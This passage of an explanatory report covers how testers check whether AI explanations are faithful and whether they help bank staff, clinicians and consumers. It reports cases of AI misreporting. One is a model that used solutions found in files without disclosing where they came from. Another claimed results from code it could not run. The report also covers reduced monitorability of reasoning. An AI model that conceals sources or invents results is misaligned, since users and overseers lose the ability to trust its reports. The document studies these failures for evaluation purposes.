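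Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a more realistic version of the test. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software. It checked whether the model's final message told the user where the solution came from. Mythos 5.1 used a solution from the files without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Three other recent Claude models had lower rates and three had higher ones, but the sample was too small to reliably distinguish Mythos 5.1 from the three with lower rates.

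The same card has a score for "unfaithful thinking", which Anthropic defines as behaviour in the reasoning text that would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the output meant for users. The score compares two texts that the model wrote and does not compare either with the model's computation. A model that gave the same false reason in its reasoning and its final answer would get a good score, so a bank could not rely on the score to check the reasons a model gives. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

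Newer models are not always easier to check. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Anthropic's card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, again covers honesty and the model's internals (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Altering the written reasoning

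A hint test looks for causes that the text leaves out. Another group of tests checks whether the text affects the answer at all. Suppose a model writes that an applicant earns $4,000 a month and owes $1,800 a month in debt payments, that this is 45% of her income, that the limit is 40%, and that the bank should refuse her. A tester can interfere with this reasoning in several ways:

- *Cut it.* Stop the text after the income figure and make the model answer at once. If it still recommends refusal, the later steps were probably unnecessary.
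- *Corrupt it.* Change 45% to 25% and let the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, the ratio may not have mattered.
- *Reword it.* Keep the meaning but change the phrasing. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the stated argument.

Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found, as Young reports, that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task. A vendor's result on mathematics problems therefore doesn't show whether the same model relies on its written reasoning when it assesses a loan.

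If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used its stated reasoning, or it may have corrected the claim that $1,800 is 25% of $4,000. The applicant might also have a recent default that would justify refusal, as under loan model A. A tester needs to read the continuation before counting the case as a failure.

If corrupting a model's stated reasoning changes its answer, that suggests the model used the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be incomplete. Suppose a loan officer writes "I don't like this one" in a note, and the model writes a biased but coherent argument for refusing the loan, then refuses it on that basis. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the corruption test. It would fail a hint test, however, because it doesn't mention the note that prompted it. Testers therefore need both tests to check whether the stated reasons were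 used and whether they are complete.

Some researchers now also use altered reasoning for training. *CRoS* (2026) describes a reward based on scrambled reasoning, meant to make a model's answer depend more closely on its reasoning. In one of its examples, the prompt included false metadata that gave a wrong answer. The trained model calculated the right answer, wrote that the metadata suggested a different one, and then gave the wrong answer. The training had made the metadata's influence visible without removing it, which helps only if someone reads the reasoning.

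A deployer may be unable to run these tests, because the tester has to insert part of a response and have the model continue from there. Anthropic does not generally offer this to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 or later models, so a bank that uses one of them has to ask the provider for the results or choose an open-weight model.

### Predicting answers on changed inputs

A third approach is to test whether the explanation helps somebody predict the model's other answers, without examining how the model reached the original one. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who differ only in age. If a model predicts heart disease for one and not the other, its explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

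Their test uses a second language model as the predictor. It sees a case, the first model's answer and a slightly different case, and predicts how the first model will answer that one. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. The researchers get the true answer by running the first model, and calculate:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

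If the predictor is right on 80 of 100 cases without the explanation and 85 with it, its errors fall from 20 to 15, so the gain is 5/20, or 25%. A gain of 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means that it made the predictor less accurate.

As with feature attribution, the choice of changed cases matters. If the second case differs too much from the first, the predictor needs facts that the explanation could not be expected to contain. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which also avoids most cases describing patients or applicants who could not exist. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors.

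Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. These gains are modest but larger than the hint results might suggest, because an explanation can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly.

After reading the explanation, all five predictors got the answer wrong in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, saying that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

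The wider data mostly don't support the idea, suggested by that example, that models may conceal social bias. When the task was to predict income, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that are most relevant to the task. This would be a problem for a lender even without concealed bias, since those features are the reasons given in a refusal letter.

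Other work uses the same before-and-after design. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own reasons with feature attributions put into words, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

### Finding the cause of an unexpected answer

Mayne and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, whereas Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and then investigated it with experiments. Their automated system, CHIVE, has a language model propose causes, edit the prompt to test each one and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

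In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function with two inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said the function's results ranged from 2 to 9, when they ranged from 2 to 11. After the testing system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names had caused the mistake, and a user could establish this without relying on anything the model wrote about itself. A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2.

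Two research groups disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign of special self-knowledge. The experiments differ in models, tasks and training, so both results could be right. A deployer can leave the question open, because a model with some self-knowledge can still give a false reason in a particular case.

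Training a model to write better explanations has had mixed results. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, explanations from the trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. A bank should be wary of treating extra detail as a sign of accuracy.

### Language models that explain another model

A language model often explains a decision it did not make. For example, a bank may keep its conventional credit model and use a language model to explain the results to staff or customers. These explanations are easier to test because the bank can run the credit model on altered applications as often as it likes.

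Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, studied systems of this kind, in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. Their scoring method works as follows:

1. An evaluator, which is another language model, reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a change to the input and the output that the explanation implies.
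2. The researchers make each change and run the target model.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match what the target model did.

If an explanation attributes a refusal to high card use, for example, the evaluator might predict that the credit model will approve the application once card use falls to 10%. The model's actual decision then determines whether the prediction was right, regardless of the evaluator's opinion of the explanation. The evaluator can still affect the score by misreading the explanation or proposing an invalid change.

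The main experiment used three programs, each trained with different goals, that play the survival game Crafter. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of explaining the programs' moves in 41 scenarios. Their method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by running the program on edited game states, and removes those that fail.

| Source of the explanation | Predictions that held | Fluency (0 to 1) |
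|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with each doubtful claim tested (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Testing the claims in the model's draft more than doubled the score, while asking the model to reconsider the draft barely improved it. Some of the gain from testing may have come from running the program more often, since no comparison system got the same number of extra runs. More than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong.

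The method's weakness is that each explanation determines its own test. "The model refuses applicants with an unpaid bankruptcy" is easy to predict from, so it may score well while leaving out most of what the model does. An explanation of how income, card use and past defaults combine requires harder predictions, so the evaluator has more chances to fail. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and report a separate score for how informative each explanation is, but a language model assigns that score, so the result again depends on a judge's opinion. They suggest adding a fixed set of test cases that does not depend on the explanation, like the one Mayne and colleagues already use.

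An evaluator may also fill the gaps in a vague explanation with general knowledge. Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on models of credit risk, diabetes and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74 against 0.70 for FAX, though it had never examined the models it was explaining. It could guess that high blood sugar raises the risk of diabetes, and so could the evaluator. When the researchers retrained the reoffending model without the number of prior crimes, the language model without tools scored 0.54 on that task, down from 0.78.

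A bank can guard against this by having the evaluator predict first without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, and counting only how much the explanation improves the predictions. It should also include applicants on whom its credit model departs from common sense, because a plausible guess will be wrong in those cases.

### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and try to translate them into concepts. If this worked well, an auditor could compare the model's stated reason with what it had represented internally. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, writes a description of the activations at a chosen word.

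Anthropic used this tool in its September card, mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1 and on conversations that its monitoring had already flagged. In one of them, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that conversation. At those words, the tool produced descriptions such as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This closely matches what happened, but the model's inability to run code had already shown that the statement was false. The tool added evidence that the model represented the statement as invented, which would matter more when nobody could check the facts.

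Karvonen and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They gave a predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor could also consult one of three tools that read activations: the autoencoder just described, sparse autoencoders, or *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor did no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

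The descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. In the loan example, the letter claims that high card use led to the refusal, but the tool might show only that the model had represented both "high card use" and "refusal".

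The tools did help in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, because the hidden concept stood out from the rest of the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change the activations instead of just reading them, since these would come close to running the experiment. But as of late 2026, an auditor with access to the model's internals would learn more about an ordinary decision by editing the prompt and rerunning the model than by using these tools.

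### What a bank or hospital can accept

A language model's account of its own decision is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it isn't sufficient evidence for a refusal letter. Such letters must still comply with Regulation B, even though the federal guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI.

The safest arrangement is for a conventional model to make the credit decision and a tested procedure to select the reasons. The language model then only puts those reasons into plain English, and the bank can compare each sentence with the list it supplied. Where the task allows, the language model can instead write a short program that calculates the answer. The program shows exactly how it calculated the answer, although it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program.

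If a language model does make the recommendation, the bank should test the stated reason on the case itself. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 28 of 30 runs and gives high card use as the reason. The bank changes card use to an ordinary level, adjusts the related figures to match, and runs the application another 30 times. If refusals fall to 9, the reason has good support. If they fall only to 26, the bank should not send the letter until it has tried removing the other problems too, because more than one problem may be enough for a refusal on its own. At the cost of CHIVE's investigations, a bank can afford this testing for a loan decision.

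Hospitals can accept a less complete explanation when a clinician makes the decision. If an assistant recommends treatment for sepsis and cites a lactate result and a passage from the hospital's guideline, a doctor can look up both. This evidence may justify the treatment even if it did not lead the assistant to recommend it. But the doctor cannot see an influence that the assistant left out, such as a note from the previous shift suggesting a viral infection. The hospital can look for such omissions by removing these notes from a sample of real cases and recording how often the recommendation changes even though the assistant's original reasons did not mention the note.

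Both organisations should ask the provider which version of the model it tested, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers. They should also repeat their own tests when the version changes. Kim and colleagues warn that even a "verified" explanation has passed only particular checks on particular inputs. They call for independent validation and human review before anyone uses systems like theirs in finance or health care.

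## Experiments with people who read explanations

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be no help to the nurse or applicant who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers run experiments with people, usually of three kinds:

- *Predicting the model.* Participants study the model or its explanations, then guess its output for a new case. Good guesses show that they understood how it works.
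- *Deciding with the model.* One group gets the model's output alone and another gets the output with an explanation. The researchers compare how often each group decides correctly.
- *Catching mistakes.* Some of the outputs are wrong, and the researchers count how many the participants reject. Accepting a wrong output is known as *over-reliance*.

### A price model that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people that measured all three. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with nearly the same predictions. The formula was necessarily a faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

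In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. Participants were less accurate on average than the model, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

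Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this by warning some participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The disadvantage of seeing the formula was also absent from an experiment in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. That experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise the order. Both measures are easy to copy. For example, a hospital could ask a doctor for her own assessment before it shows her the model's score.

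### Decisions with and without an explanation

Many later experiments have compared explained outputs with unexplained ones. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given an explained AI output did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given the AI output alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points.

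Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was a statistically non-significant 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Results from specialists look similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map meant to show which pixels mattered to the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

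An average effect near zero can hide two larger, opposite effects. If an explanation makes people more willing to agree with the model, they will do better when the model is right and worse when it is wrong. An experiment that uses only correct advice will measure only the gain. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct, so it gives no evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

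### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians were shown AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

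Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but few seem to have done so. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a full recovery.

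### Consumers and wrong refusals

The largest experiment on credit comes from a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions as if they were the applicant. Participants earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make errors. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals:

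- *Wrong data.* The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile.
- *Reliance on one input.* The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts, and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- *A missing input.* The algorithm took no account of an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The table gives the share who challenged each wrongful refusal, and the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

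| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one input | Missing input | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with averages for past applicants | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the inputs used, with their importance and direction | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The inputs used, with importance, direction, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

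Information about how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at catching the wrong data but worse at catching the other two errors. The exact rule, which was the most complete account of the decision, worsened their performance the most. People who saw which inputs mattered were more confident and better at naming the most important one (83% to 85% did so, against 67%), but they caught fewer of the algorithm's mistakes.

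Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this explanation, but the effect of adding the rule fits it well.

The researchers used their own predictions of missed payments to decide which refusals counted as wrong, so a participant could reasonably have disagreed about the second and third. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compares explanations with each other and cannot show whether any of them is better than none. The results do suggest that a refusal letter listing the main reasons can help an applicant find a mistake in her file, but is a poor way for her to discover that the lender ignored her income, because the letter does not mention what the lender left out.

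### Explanations written by language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong. Each question came with a language model's answer, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

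| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. Part of that gap may be due to more careful people opening more links.

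Which format gives the highest overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, people's accuracy averaged 52.6% with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right nine times in ten, explanations alone would give higher accuracy than sources alone, 72.1% against 69.2%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could therefore report that explanations had helped while its staff were catching fewer errors.

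Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. When a wrong answer came with a self-contradictory explanation, participants were correct 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Readers will probably lose this warning sign as models become better at writing consistent text.

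Step-by-step reasoning gives readers more to check, but they don't necessarily check it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which people read flawed reasoning chains. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning, which sometimes contained a single planted error. The 50 participants preferred layouts that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts. However, they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text, and they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong in the layouts they preferred. The sample is small for six formats, but as in the credit experiment, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how well it worked.

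### When explanations reduce over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result with mazes. Across five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

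On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change over-reliance, but on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) it reduced over-reliance. When the researchers wrote the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

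Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. A small maze is so quick to solve that following the coloured path saves no time. In a large maze, following the path is far easier than searching for the exit, so more people check.

Task difficulty alone does not explain why the mazes differ from the other experiments, since the factual questions were also hard and explanations made over-reliance worse. Expertise does not explain it either, since clinicians gained little from explanations and untrained maze-solvers gained a lot. However, none of these experiments gave the same task to experts and novices. Format clearly mattered in the mazes, where a coloured line over the maze exposed the error, but no format works everywhere. Highlighting on an X-ray did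 little for the clinicians.

These results seem to depend most on whether readers can easily compare the explanation with something they already have. A person solving a maze can see the walls, the reader of the Brazil answer can divide two numbers, and the credit applicant can compare the algorithm's data with their own profile. More than nine in ten participants caught the error in the credit data, whichever explanation they saw. A highlighted X-ray shows which areas the model used, but the clinician still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right. This interpretation draws on very different experiments, and only the maze studies directly varied the effort needed to check.

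The maze path also does not have to be faithful. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, however the program chose it. An explanation can therefore help a person check an answer without describing how the model reached it. That is enough for a doctor who needs the right diagnosis, but a refused loan applicant has a legal right to the lender's actual reasons.

Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared people working with AI against the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when participants got explanations but were never told the right answers. When they got explanations and the right answers, it did better by 0.30, but this figure rests on only 24 results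 and its credible interval includes zero.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may account for the difference. If feedback is the cause, explanations should work better in hospitals than in lending. A nurse often finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a loan officer seldom finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### A named reader and a named task

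Testers can't check whether outputs are "appropriately explainable", as the Canadian guideline requires, until someone specifies who will read the explanation and what that person must do with it. In the credit experiment, listing the inputs used helped people who were looking for wrong data but hindered people who were looking for a missing input, so a lender could truthfully cite either result.

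The right explanation also depends on the reader. Seeing the apartment model's formula made ordinary participants worse at catching the bathroom error, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the model's weakness by reading that formula. An auditor should therefore get the formula, while a buyer may be better off with a warning that the apartment is unusual.

Asking readers for their opinion, as NIST suggests, can't replace a test. In the credit experiment, a survey would have led the lender to choose a worse explanation. Of the people who saw all the available data, 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups, which did worse overall.

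A bank could fail a requirement that names the reader and the task, such as "Loan officers who review refusals must catch more wrong refusals when they see the explanation than when they see only the recommendation, without sending back many more correct ones."

### A minimal user test

A bank could test such a requirement in an afternoon, using past cases:

1. *Choose the cases.* Take 20 past refusals, and have senior underwriters agree in advance that 12 are right and 8 are wrong. The wrong ones should include both data errors and cases where the model ignored something relevant.
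2. *Form the groups.* Assign loan officers at random to see either the model's recommendation alone or the recommendation with its explanation. Everyone judges the same cases, in random order.
3. *Add a placebo.* Give a third group explanations with shuffled contents. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind, in which clinicians unknowingly received explanations that paired inputs with the wrong contributions.
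4. *Count two things separately.* Record how many wrong refusals each group catches and how many correct ones it sends back.
5. *Set the pass mark first.* Decide how large an improvement would justify using the explanation before seeing any results.

With 40 officers in each group, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals sent back |
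|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 128 of 320 (40%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| With explanation | 176 of 320 (55%) | 53 of 480 (11%) |
| With shuffled explanation | 134 of 320 (42%) | 50 of 480 (10%) |

Here the explanation helps because of its content, since the shuffled version does little. If officers with the real explanation had also sent back 25% of the correct refusals, the explanation would mostly have made them more suspicious of every refusal. If the shuffled version had worked as well as the real one, the bank would need to check whether officers were reading the explanations at all.

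The test needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. By that standard, detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 170 independent judgements in each group. Forty officers who each judge eight wrong refusals give 320 judgements. These count as fewer than 320 independent judgements because each officer makes several, but they are probably still enough. A hospital with a dozen nurses could not reliably detect such a difference and would have to pool its results with other hospitals.

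Staff using a chat assistant can reply to a wrong answer as well as reject it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore also measures the share of wrong first answers that user feedback turned into correct ones. A hospital could measure this as well as counting the errors staff catch.

In the bank's test, 40% of the refusals are wrong. Errors should be much less common in daily work, and people who rarely see one probably check less carefully, so the test likely overstates how many they would catch. The bank can get a more realistic figure by adding a few deliberately wrong refusals to the normal queue, as long as it removes them before any letters go out.

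## What a record of testing should contain

A bank or hospital that buys a model can seldom run all of these tests itself. A hospital may have too few nurses for a user test, or the provider may refuse to retrain the model on shuffled outcomes. The buyer depends on the provider's records for any test it cannot run.

### The model card

The best-known format for such a record is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to release a one- or two-page card with each model, giving results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

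A model card has nine sections, covering topics such as the model's version, intended use, test data, results and caveats. Developers are supposed to give the threshold at which the model makes a positive prediction and explain why they chose it. They also list the conditions that could affect performance separately from the conditions they tested. For example, face detectors are often less accurate in poor light, so if a card lists lighting as relevant but reports no test of it, the buyer can see that the test is missing.

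One of the sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its overall error rates ranged from 4% to 14%, but its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also warns that nobody had tested the program by race or skin type, and that it is unsuitable for detecting emotions.

The format's main weakness, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged, is that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, so they also recommended outside audits. The card has no section on explanations, although developers may add one.

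### Two records of the same model

An invented example shows how much the contents of a record matter. A company sells hospitals an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its first record is very short:

> Kidney alert, version 2.1. Warns ward staff about patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Accuracy: 88%.

The figure is correct, but 20% of the patients in the company's test developed the injury, so a model that never gave an alert would have been 80% accurate. The second record describes the same test using *sensitivity*, the share of affected patients who got an alert, and *specificity*, the share of unaffected patients who did not.

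| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, released March 2026; record last updated October 2026 |
| Intended use | Adults on general wards; a nurse reads the alert and decides whether to call a doctor |
| Unsuitable uses | Children, intensive care, patients on dialysis |
| Outcome predicted | Blood creatinine reaching 1.5 times the patient's usual level within 48 hours |
| Threshold | A score of 0.30, chosen on earlier data |
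| Test sites and dates | Three teaching hospitals, January to June 2025; none supplied training data |
| Patients | 5,000, of whom 1,000 (20%) developed the injury |
| Pass mark, set before the test | Sensitivity of at least 75% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (95% confidence interval 77% to 82%) |
| Specificity | 90% (89% to 91%) |
| Sensitivity by group | Under 75: 84% (81% to 87%). Aged 75 and over: 74% (69% to 78%). Transplant recipients: 60% (45% to 73%), from 45 cases |
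| Untested conditions | Small hospitals; wards that wait more than six hours for blood results; effect on patients, since staff did not see the alerts during the test |
| Explanations | Each alert lists the three inputs that raised the score most, according to SHAP |
| Tests of the explanations | In 500 alerts, resetting the three listed inputs to ordinary values stopped 62%; resetting three random inputs stopped 9%. In a trial with 60 nurses, the reasons did not clearly help them spot false alerts |
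| Tester | The company; no outside test |
| Monitoring | Sensitivity and specificity recalculated every three months at hospitals that share data |

A hospital that is thinking of buying the alert could put its questions to each record:

| The new hospital's question | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| What does the alert predict? | Kidney injury, undefined | A stated rise in creatinine within 48 hours |
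| What share of cases will it miss? | No answer | About one in five, if the patients are similar |
| How many alerts will be false? | No answer | The hospital can estimate this from its own rate of kidney injury |
| Could we use a lower threshold? | No answer | Only after a new test, since the results are for 0.30 |
| Does it work for older patients? | No answer | Less well; it misses about one case in four |
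| Does it work for transplant recipients? | No answer | Too few cases to tell |
| Will it work with our slow laboratory? | No answer | Untested |
| Are the reasons it gives true? | No answer | Much better than random ones, but not fully confirmed |
| Will the reasons help our nurses? | No answer | Probably not much |
| Will our patients do better? | No answer | Untested |

The hospital can use the entries marked "untested" to decide what to test itself. It might run the alert silently for a few months to see how the delay in blood results affects the alert, and choose not to repeat the test on younger adults.

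In 38% of the alerts the company tested, resetting the three inputs listed in the explanation did not stop the alert. The listed reasons may have been wrong in those cases, or the patient may have had other problems that were enough to trigger an alert, as with loan model A. The record gives the hospital enough detail to ask the company which was the case.

Even the second record has a serious limitation. If the company had also tested the alert at a fourth hospital, got a sensitivity of 55% and left that result out, readers could not tell from the record. Somebody has to see the underlying test reports or run an independent test, because adding more fields cannot solve this problem.

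### NIST's draft template

NIST's draft standard AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is the most detailed of the new templates. Released in July 2026, it covers documents that a provider publishes about a dataset or a model, even if the model is not public. NIST plans to submit the final text to the US committee that takes part in the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

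The standard would be voluntary. A provider would have to complete every "required" field to claim conformity. It should normally complete the "recommended" fields too, but could claim conformity without them.

The base template for models has eight fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Only the identifying descriptors are required. Governance is recommended, and the other fields, including evaluation, are optional. A provider could therefore conform to the base template without reporting any tests.

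NIST made the base template flexible to suit any organisation, and expects *profiles* to add detail. A profile divides the fields into subfields and can make them stricter for a particular setting. The draft includes a default profile with about 70 fields and subfields, intended for a wide range of models. The table lists those that matter most for testing.

| What the provider records | Status in the default profile |
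|---|---|
| Evaluation as a whole | Recommended |
| Evaluation methods, including which parts people carried out and which were automated | Recommended |
| Datasets used for evaluation | Recommended |
| Metrics and results, which the provider may separate by use | Recommended |
| The use to which each set of results applies | Required if the provider reports results separately for more than one use |
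| Overall and subgroup performance | Optional |
| Robustness under distribution shift or attack | Optional |
| Reliability of the results, such as confidence intervals | Optional |
| Performance limitations | Recommended if tests revealed limits that users might not notice |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional |
| Risk analysis, including known residual risks | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or similar ones |
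| Monitoring methods | Recommended |
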